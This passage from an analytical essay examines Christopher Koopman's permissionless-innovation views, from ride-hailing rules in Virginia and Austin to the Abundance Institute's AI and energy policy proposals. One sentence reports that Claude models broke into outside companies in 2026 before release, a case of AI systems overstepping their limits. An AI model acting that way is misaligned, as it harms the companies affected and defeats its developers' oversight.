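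Insurance shows how markets and rules can work together. Uber's $1 million policy applied only while a passenger was in the car, and some insurers cancelled drivers' personal policies on learning that they worked for Uber. In their comments to the Federal Trade Commission, Koopman and colleagues say that insurers began in January 2015 to cover the time when the app was on and the car was empty, for an extra $6 to $8 a month. They credit this to states that had left the market open. But California and Colorado had legalised ride-hailing with insurance requirements attached, and requiring drivers to have cover creates steady demand for it. Virginia later required cover of at least $50,000 per injured person for drivers with the app on and no passenger, according to CCMTA's *Transportation network companies*.

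### The Virginia fee

By February 2015, several states had made Uber and Lyft legal by creating a new category, the "transportation network company", with its own permits and duties. Both companies welcomed these laws, but Koopman objected to them that month in *Today's Solutions, Tomorrow's Problems*, his contribution to a debate in Cato Unbound hosted by the libertarian Cato Institute. He thought the laws protected Uber and Lyft from the next start-up just as the old rules had protected taxis from them. He wrote that "the watchword going forward" should be "permissionless innovation".

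Koopman's example was Virginia, where a law then pending would charge any ride-hailing company $100,000 to enter the market and $60,000 every year after that. A flat fee is hardest on the smallest companies. The entry fee comes to $2 a ride for a company giving 50,000 rides in its first year, but one cent a ride for a company giving 10 million. If neither company grows, each pays $340,000 over five years, or $1.36 a ride for the small one and about two-thirds of a cent for the large one.

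Koopman was right about the fee, and the state soon agreed. Virginia DMV's *Transportation Network Companies* (2016) acknowledged that Virginia charged substantially more than most states and might be keeping competitors out. The department drafted an alternative, which became law through Virginia General Assembly's *Filing and application fees for transportation network companies* (2017) and took effect that July. Instead of the old entry fee, a company can now pay a $20 surcharge each time it buys a driver's record from the state. A start-up that checks 200 drivers pays $4,000. The old fee is cheaper only for a company that buys more than 5,000 records in its first year.

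This episode fits the theory of capture less neatly than it first appears to. The fee did favour large firms, but the department used the money to cover the cost of supervising them, which is enough to explain the fee. The regulator also proposed the fix itself, at the expense of the companies it was supposedly protecting. Koopman's essay makes a good case for checking how a rule affects small firms, but a less persuasive one for having no ride-hailing law at all, since Virginia solved the problem by changing one section.

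### Baker, Asher-Schapiro and Koopman's rejoinder

Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, agreed with part of this argument. In the same Cato Unbound exchange, he wrote that taxi companies had used their hold over regulators to limit competition, and he credited Uber with ending this. But he thought that exempting Uber from rules its rivals had to follow was a hidden subsidy, like the advantage Amazon gained by avoiding collecting sales tax for years. He also thought that a traveller getting into a cab at an airport at two in the morning should not have to research its brakes. He wanted one set of rules for everyone, modernised where necessary and copied from Uber's own where those were good.

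Ratings can't fix some of the problems Baker lists. Extra cars cause congestion and pollution for people who don't use the apps. Poorer riders may have no credit card, and where there are no accessible cars, wheelchair users have no ride to rate. In 2016, a disability advocate told the Virginia DMV that blind, deaf and autistic riders were generally enthusiastic about the apps, while people with impaired mobility complained that few vehicles could take a wheelchair.

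Baker also wanted drivers to earn at least the minimum wage after expenses. Avi Asher-Schapiro, a journalist who had reported on Uber's drivers, focused his reply on work. He considered the "sharing economy" a flattering name for insecure work. He described a former marine in Los Angeles who cleared $1,200 a week when he began driving in 2014 and quit in January 2015, when his pay had dropped to $400. Uber had cut its fares to compete with Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar. Other drivers could not afford to leave because they had borrowed to buy their cars.

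Koopman answered both men in a short rejoinder. He conceded that there might be little sharing in the sharing economy, and said the term was shorthand for markets that use the internet to put underused assets to work. He thought the problems his critics described were failings of particular firms, and that each gave a competitor the chance to make money by "improving the customer experience". He warned against regulating a whole industry based on anecdotes.

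The warning is fair as far as one marine is concerned, but the rest of the rejoinder doesn't really answer the objection. Low pay for drivers doesn't make the service worse for customers, who may like the lower fares that result. A rival could attract drivers by paying more, but only if it could also find them enough passengers.

### Why two companies dominate

The main question is whether a new rival can get started. Uber and Lyft have long shared nearly the whole American ride-hailing market. Under Koopman's theory, the explanation is permits and fees. The alternative explanation is network effects. Riders prefer the app with the most drivers because the wait is shorter, and drivers prefer the app with the most riders.

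Virginia's fees can't be the main cause, because the same two companies dominate in states that charged far less, and they still dominate in Virginia years after the change. Austin, Texas, is a better test. Uber and Lyft left the city in 2016 after voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Several small services moved in and operated under that rule, but they couldn't compete with Uber and Lyft, which came back when the state overrode the city in 2017 and soon recovered most of the market.

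Entry barriers still do harm, because a newcomer competing with an established network has little money to spare for a $100,000 fee. But removing the fee will not produce the competition that Koopman relies on to discipline bad firms, and in Austin the lighter rules helped the incumbents.

### Driverless cars and the frozen definition

Koopman's most original objection in 2015 was that the new laws defined the industry by one business model, in which a person drives a car that the company doesn't own. Uber had just announced research on self-driving cars with Carnegie Mellon University, and he predicted that lawmakers would have to reopen the debate each time the industry outgrew that definition. In the meantime, a company with a driverless service would have to ask permission.

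In August 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Regulation of Passenger Carriers* still defined a transportation network company as one that connects passengers with "TNC partners", each of them a person authorised to use a "personal vehicle". The state has relaxed the ownership rule slightly, since Virginia DMV's *TNC Partner Vehicle Requirements* also allow authorised rental cars. A company that runs its own fleet of driverless taxis still falls outside the category and would have to operate under a different one.

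In California, reopening the debate meant setting up separate permits for driverless passenger services. Regulators took until August 2023 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Koopman had foreseen this process, but it only delayed the service, and Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities.

The delay also had a benefit. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. A passenger's star rating would not have revealed the fault, and a lawsuit would have taken years. The department could take the cars off the road at once because Cruise needed a permit to operate them.

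## The Abundance Institute's agenda for AI and energy

Koopman brought his distrust of permits to the Abundance Institute, but when discussing AI he talks mostly about attitude. "Pessimism is a choice," he told the University of Utah, and he thinks stagnation is one too. He imagines a Utah where clean power is so plentiful that nobody worries about its price. In *AI's Promise vs. Panic* (2024), an American Potential podcast interview, he placed the fear of AI in a long history of panics over new technologies.

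This outlook explains why Koopman wants to reach lawmakers before a technology becomes controversial, and before the innovators he speaks for exist. But it doesn't determine what lawmakers should do, since someone can be hopeful about AI and still want companies to report accidents. The institute's detailed proposals come mainly from his colleagues.

### The March 2025 submission

Early in 2025 the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan, a list of steps to keep the United States ahead in AI. Neil Chilson and Josh Smith, who lead the institute's AI and energy work, submitted a long response, *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025). They wrote expressly in their own names and not for the institute, so Koopman may not agree with every item, though they cite two of his articles in support.

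They asked the president to declare a single national regime for AI that is "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". Under this use-based regulation, the government would regulate what people do with an AI system rather than the general-purpose model itself. A bank that used a model to decide on loans would have to obey lending law, but the company that trained the model would need no approval to train it. Chilson and Smith argue that models "pose no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes". That is hard to reconcile with the Claude models that broke into outside companies in 2026, before Anthropic had released them to any customer.

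Chilson and Smith would use federal money to pressure states over their AI laws. Agencies would specify when a state's AI laws disqualify it from programmes such as BEAD, which pays for broadband, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Projects in "AI-friendly" states would get priority for federal permits. The executive order of December 2025 used broadband money in much the same way, though there is no evidence that the White House got the idea from Chilson and Smith.

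They would also exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that interfere with their contracts. The largest AI companies sell to the government and most start-ups don't, so this exemption would give established firms the kind of advantage that Koopman objected to in Virginia.

Chilson and Smith also want the attorney general to support a private suit under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Such a suit would be difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs the law affects.

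### A right to compute, liability and the sandbox

Chilson and Smith's boldest proposal for Congress is a right to compute, which would put Thierer's burden of proof into statute. Any government restriction on owning or lawfully using computing resources would have to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts usually reserve this test for laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech, and uphold ordinary business rules if the legislature had a rational reason for them. A county that wanted to limit a data centre's hours because of noise might have to prove that no less restrictive rule would work.

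Chilson and Smith took their wording for the right to compute from a Montana bill, SB 212, which has since become law. The bill also included a safety duty, which its title describes as "requiring shutdowns of AI-controlled critical infrastructure".

Chilson and Smith divide liability between the developer, which builds a model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product. Suppose a clinic builds an app on another company's model, and the app tells a patient to stop taking a vital medicine. Chilson and Smith would generally have the patient sue the clinic. They argue that developers can't foresee every use of their models, and that fear of lawsuits would make them restrict useful tools and avoid sensitive subjects. Small and open-source developers would be the least able to afford lawyers.

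This makes sense if the clinic caused the harm, for example by removing a warning, but much less sense if the fault lies in the model, which the clinic can't inspect or repair. Scholars of law and economics, the subject Koopman taught, often favour putting liability on whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, and sometimes that is the developer. The effect on competition is also less clear than Chilson and Smith suggest. Many AI start-ups are deployers that build on models from a few large companies, so moving liability to deployers could protect Google and burden its smallest customers.

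A year later, in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) rejected the charge that preemption means immunity, pointing out that the White House's new legislative framework would leave general tort law in force. But he and Smith had earlier suggested going further than the White House's plan, with a "negative liability law" that would limit what developers owe for damage that third parties do with their models.

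The submission's federal sandbox would let a company ask for temporary relief from rules that block its product. Staff would match the company with the agencies involved and help it negotiate a time-limited agreement. The agencies would monitor the results, and the sandbox's staff would recommend changes to the law. Chilson and Smith modelled the sandbox on the AI laboratory that Utah created in 2024. The sandbox is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it isn't permissionless, because officials choose whom to admit. If Koopman is right about capture, companies with lawyers and contacts will get more than their share of the places.

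### Counting bills and sorting them

Chilson and Smith justify these measures by pointing to the volume of state legislation. They counted more than 700 AI bills by the end of February 2025 and expected the total to exceed 1,000. But only about one in seven of the previous year's bills became law. At the same rate, 1,000 bills would produce about 140 laws.

A count of bills also mixes measures that the institute's staff dislike with ones they recommend, including the right to compute. The burden on a developer depends on how many laws put conflicting duties on the same model, and a few broad laws in large states could make it serious even if hundreds of other bills failed.

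In November 2025 Taylor Barkley, also on the institute's staff, gave Montana's legislators a guide to telling the two kinds apart. In his slides, *AI* (Barkley, 2025), he recommends laws that solve an actual problem, stay limited in scope and protect open-source software. The table gives the main examples.

| Laws to follow | Laws to avoid |
|---|---|
| Montana's right to compute | Colorado's AI Act |
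| Utah's SB 149, which created its AI laboratory | California's SB 53, on safety disclosures by leading developers |
| Utah's HB 452, on AI therapy | Nevada's and Illinois's bans on AI therapy |
| Bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes | New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools |
| A ban on discriminatory taxes on AI | New York's RAISE Act, on the most advanced models |

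Barkley doesn't oppose every AI rule. He accepts Utah's conditions on therapy chatbots and rejects only an outright ban. SB 53's place in the right-hand column is harder to explain, since the law relies mainly on disclosure, which Thierer generally prefers to restriction.

Barkley also cites an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that AI tools gave American consumers at least $97 billion in value in 2024, beyond what they paid. The average user would have wanted $98 to give up the tools for a month, which implies about 82 million users. The estimate is a good reason not to ban the tools, but it has little bearing on a law that leaves them on sale and requires their developers to publish safety plans.

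### The Texas bill

Koopman himself opposed a state AI bill in Texas. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator, introduced the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act just before Christmas 2024. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, reported critics' fears that it would "stall" American progress. On 24 January 2025 the *Houston Chronicle* published Koopman's article against the bill, "Could Texas strangle its AI boom before it starts?" Chilson and Smith cite the article when warning that even Republican states were considering laws like Colorado's.

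Capriglione rewrote the bill, and Governor Greg Abbott signed a narrower version on 22 June. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it more accommodating of innovation and less focused on risk, though the state attorney general has strong powers to enforce it. The law includes a sandbox and several safe harbours. According to DLA Piper (2025), a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or if it substantially follows a recognised AI risk management framework. The testing provision is a good idea because it removes a reason for companies to avoid looking for faults.

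The outcome suited Koopman's side, but there is no evidence that his article caused it. Many others also opposed the original bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* reproduces a letter in which free-market groups called it a "restrictive, blue-state model". The Transparency Coalition, in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, attributes the rewrite to the technology lobby and to Donald Trump's return to office.

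### Utah's HB 286 and the entry-barrier test

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced a much narrower bill in the institute's home state. Most of the duties in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, applied only to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, had at least $500 million in revenue the year before.

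Such a company would have to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, which the bill defines as events causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If it ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to use, it would also need a child protection plan. It would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. It would also have to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The bill would also protect whistleblowers.

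Koopman complained that Virginia's ride-hailing fee, as a flat cost, was hardest on the smallest firms. If complying with HB 286 cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one that earns $20 billion. But a start-up below the threshold would avoid nearly all of that cost. If it had trained a model large enough for the bill to cover, it would still have to protect whistleblowers and avoid materially false statements about serious risks. Training such a model costs roughly $140 million on Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour, so few founders would face even those duties.

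HB 286 therefore does far better on this test than Virginia's fee did. By Koopman's theory, it still has two weak spots. A developer's plan has to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest developers will have the most say in what those are. The 10^26 figure also writes one way of building AI into law, as Virginia's definition did with ride-hailing. A rich company that reached the same capabilities with less computation would be exempt from the catastrophe plan.

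Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, criticised Fiefia's bills in an interview with Deseret News (2026), though he wasn't announcing an institute position. He said that companies already respond quickly to market forces, and he objected to rules based on "speculative fears" and the experience of "a handful of unrepresentative users". HB 286 would have given legislators a yearly summary of incident reports, which are one way to find out whether there are only a handful of such users. Frazier also criticised a second Fiefia bill, on chatbots and children, which followed recommendations from Utah's AI policy lab. Anyone who wants sandboxes to produce evidence for lawmakers has to expect some of it to support new rules.

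A Utah House committee backed HB 286 by eight votes to none (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Then, on 12 February, the White House called it "an unfixable bill" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* reported that officials had offered Fiefia no changes that would satisfy them. The House majority leader set the bill aside without a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), and it died when the session closed in March.

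Some conservatives were unhappy about this. A Washington Examiner article, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), noted that the bill created no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue. Governor Cox said that "regulation should be left to the states", according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

Chilson's argument about consistency is a better objection to HB 286 than the one about entry. He writes that companies train a model in one state and deploy it in all of them, so the strictest state can set a national standard for people who never voted for it. Fiefia's bill resembled California's SB 53, so a developer could have reused much of its paperwork. But the bill let Utah's regulators accept only federal reporting rules, not another state's, as a substitute for Utah's own, so some duplication would have remained.

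### Power plants, permits and reactors

The institute works on energy because data centres need electricity sooner than the grid can easily supply it. At a panel covered by Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers, AI Boom Tests Limits on Power, Trade in Texas* (2026), the business professor Shon Hiatt said that American data centres already under construction could require more than 75 gigawatts within two and a half years. That is roughly equal to the demand of Texas. Chilson and Smith report that the Texas grid, which expands faster than any other in the country, added 25 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2021 to 2023. At that pace, adding 75 gigawatts would take nine years.

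Chilson and Smith credit a Texas practice called "connect and manage," which lets a new power plant join the grid quickly if it accepts that the operator may cut its output when the lines are overloaded. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, makes plants wait for long studies and often pay for upgrades before they connect. PJM added 15 gigawatts in the same period. Chilson and Smith want federal regulators to set a goal of connecting new plants and large customers within a year.

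Connect and manage is the best example of permissionless innovation in the agenda, because the operator can correct a mistake almost at once by reducing a plant's output. Critics of the wider Texas market point out that it pays plants for the power they sell and not for standing ready, and that more than 200 people died in the winter storm and blackouts of February 2021. But frozen gas equipment caused much of the damage, and connecting plants quickly had little to do with it.

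On permits, Chilson and Smith say that two out of three federal environmental reviews exceed the two-year legal limit. Reviews finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years but an average of 3.8, because a minority were very slow. Congress set the limit only in 2023, and most of these reviews must have started before then.

Chilson and Smith would exempt more types of projects and stop agencies from considering indirect or cumulative effects. Exempting routine grid upgrades seems reasonable. Ignoring cumulative effects is riskier, since ten power plants can each take a tolerable amount of water from a river that can't support all ten.

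Chilson and Smith compare the Connecticut Yankee nuclear plant, which took five years and $1 billion in today's money to build, with the new units at Vogtle in Georgia, which took 14 years and over $30 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the Vogtle units produce nearly four times as much power. Per gigawatt, the cost rose about eightfold, from roughly $1.7 billion to $14 billion, which is still terrible. Chilson and Smith blame regulation, but Vogtle also used a new reactor design, and its main contractor went bankrupt during construction.

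Chilson and Smith particularly criticize the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. Under this model, with a typical risk factor of 5 percent per sievert, giving 100,000 people one millisievert each produces five expected deaths, the same as giving 1,000 people 100 millisieverts each. They want the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to also consider timing, because a body may repair the damage from a small dose spread over years. The commission also tells plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", and they argue that this gives regulators an excuse to demand more spending whenever a plant becomes cheaper to run.

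### Presidential power and states' rights

Chilson and Smith distrust government, yet they ask a great deal of the president. They call for "muscular executive action" and would put the vice president in charge of AI policy and let the administration decide which states count as AI-friendly. The best defense is that most of the orders they propose would restrain other officials. Making agencies justify a rule by its costs and benefits, for example, doesn't give the president more power over inventors.

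This reply works for the review of federal rules but not for the funding conditions or the priority permits. Both let a president reward political allies, and a later president could use them to favour states with strict AI laws. Bypassing regulators can also backfire. When President Trump ordered the defence and energy departments to deploy reactors outside the commission's usual licensing process, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that nuclear power could lose the public's confidence without the public process.

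The institute's people also have to explain why they trust states with reactors but not with AI. In January 2025 Koopman and Eli Dourado announced a lawsuit against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Texas, Utah and the start-up Last Energy in a *Wall Street Journal* article, "A Lawless NRC Obstructs Safe Nuclear Power". In TMIA's *States and Startups Are Suing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a copy of a Wired article, Koopman says the suit "is about getting steel in the ground" and describes the institute as a "thought partner". More states and two more companies later joined the suit, according to the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025).

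The plaintiffs argue that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 leaves small, safe reactors outside the commission's licensing power. Chilson and Smith say this power belongs to the states, and they urged the Justice Department to settle in the plaintiffs' favour. Government lawyers fought the suit instead. They argued that Congress had passed a law in 2024 that implicitly accepted the commission's authority over very small reactors, according to E&E News' *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*.

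The start-ups have a real grievance about cost. Reason (2025) reports that an operating power reactor owes the commission more than $5 million a year, although the commission has said small ones might pay less. Spread over a year's output, $5 million is about 60 cents per megawatt-hour for a large reactor and $32 for a 20-megawatt one like Last Energy's. This fee raises the same problem as the Virginia fee, and Koopman's argument about entry is most convincing here.

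There is a decent case for treating reactors and AI differently. A reactor stays in one place, and the state that licenses it bears most of the risk, while an AI model is available in every state at once. Chilson's preferred framework would likewise leave states in control of zoning for data centres. The plaintiffs can also argue that they are asking a court to enforce limits Congress already set.

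But Chilson and Smith hope for cheap reactors that factories can mass-produce from a repeatable design. If a manufacturer needed a separate licence for the same design in each state, it would face the patchwork they complain about in AI. The commission has also changed since Koopman and Dourado wrote. Ho Nieh, its chairman since January 2026, has promised that it "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment", according to the American Nuclear Society. If he keeps that promise, a single federal licence may get reactors built faster than state control would.
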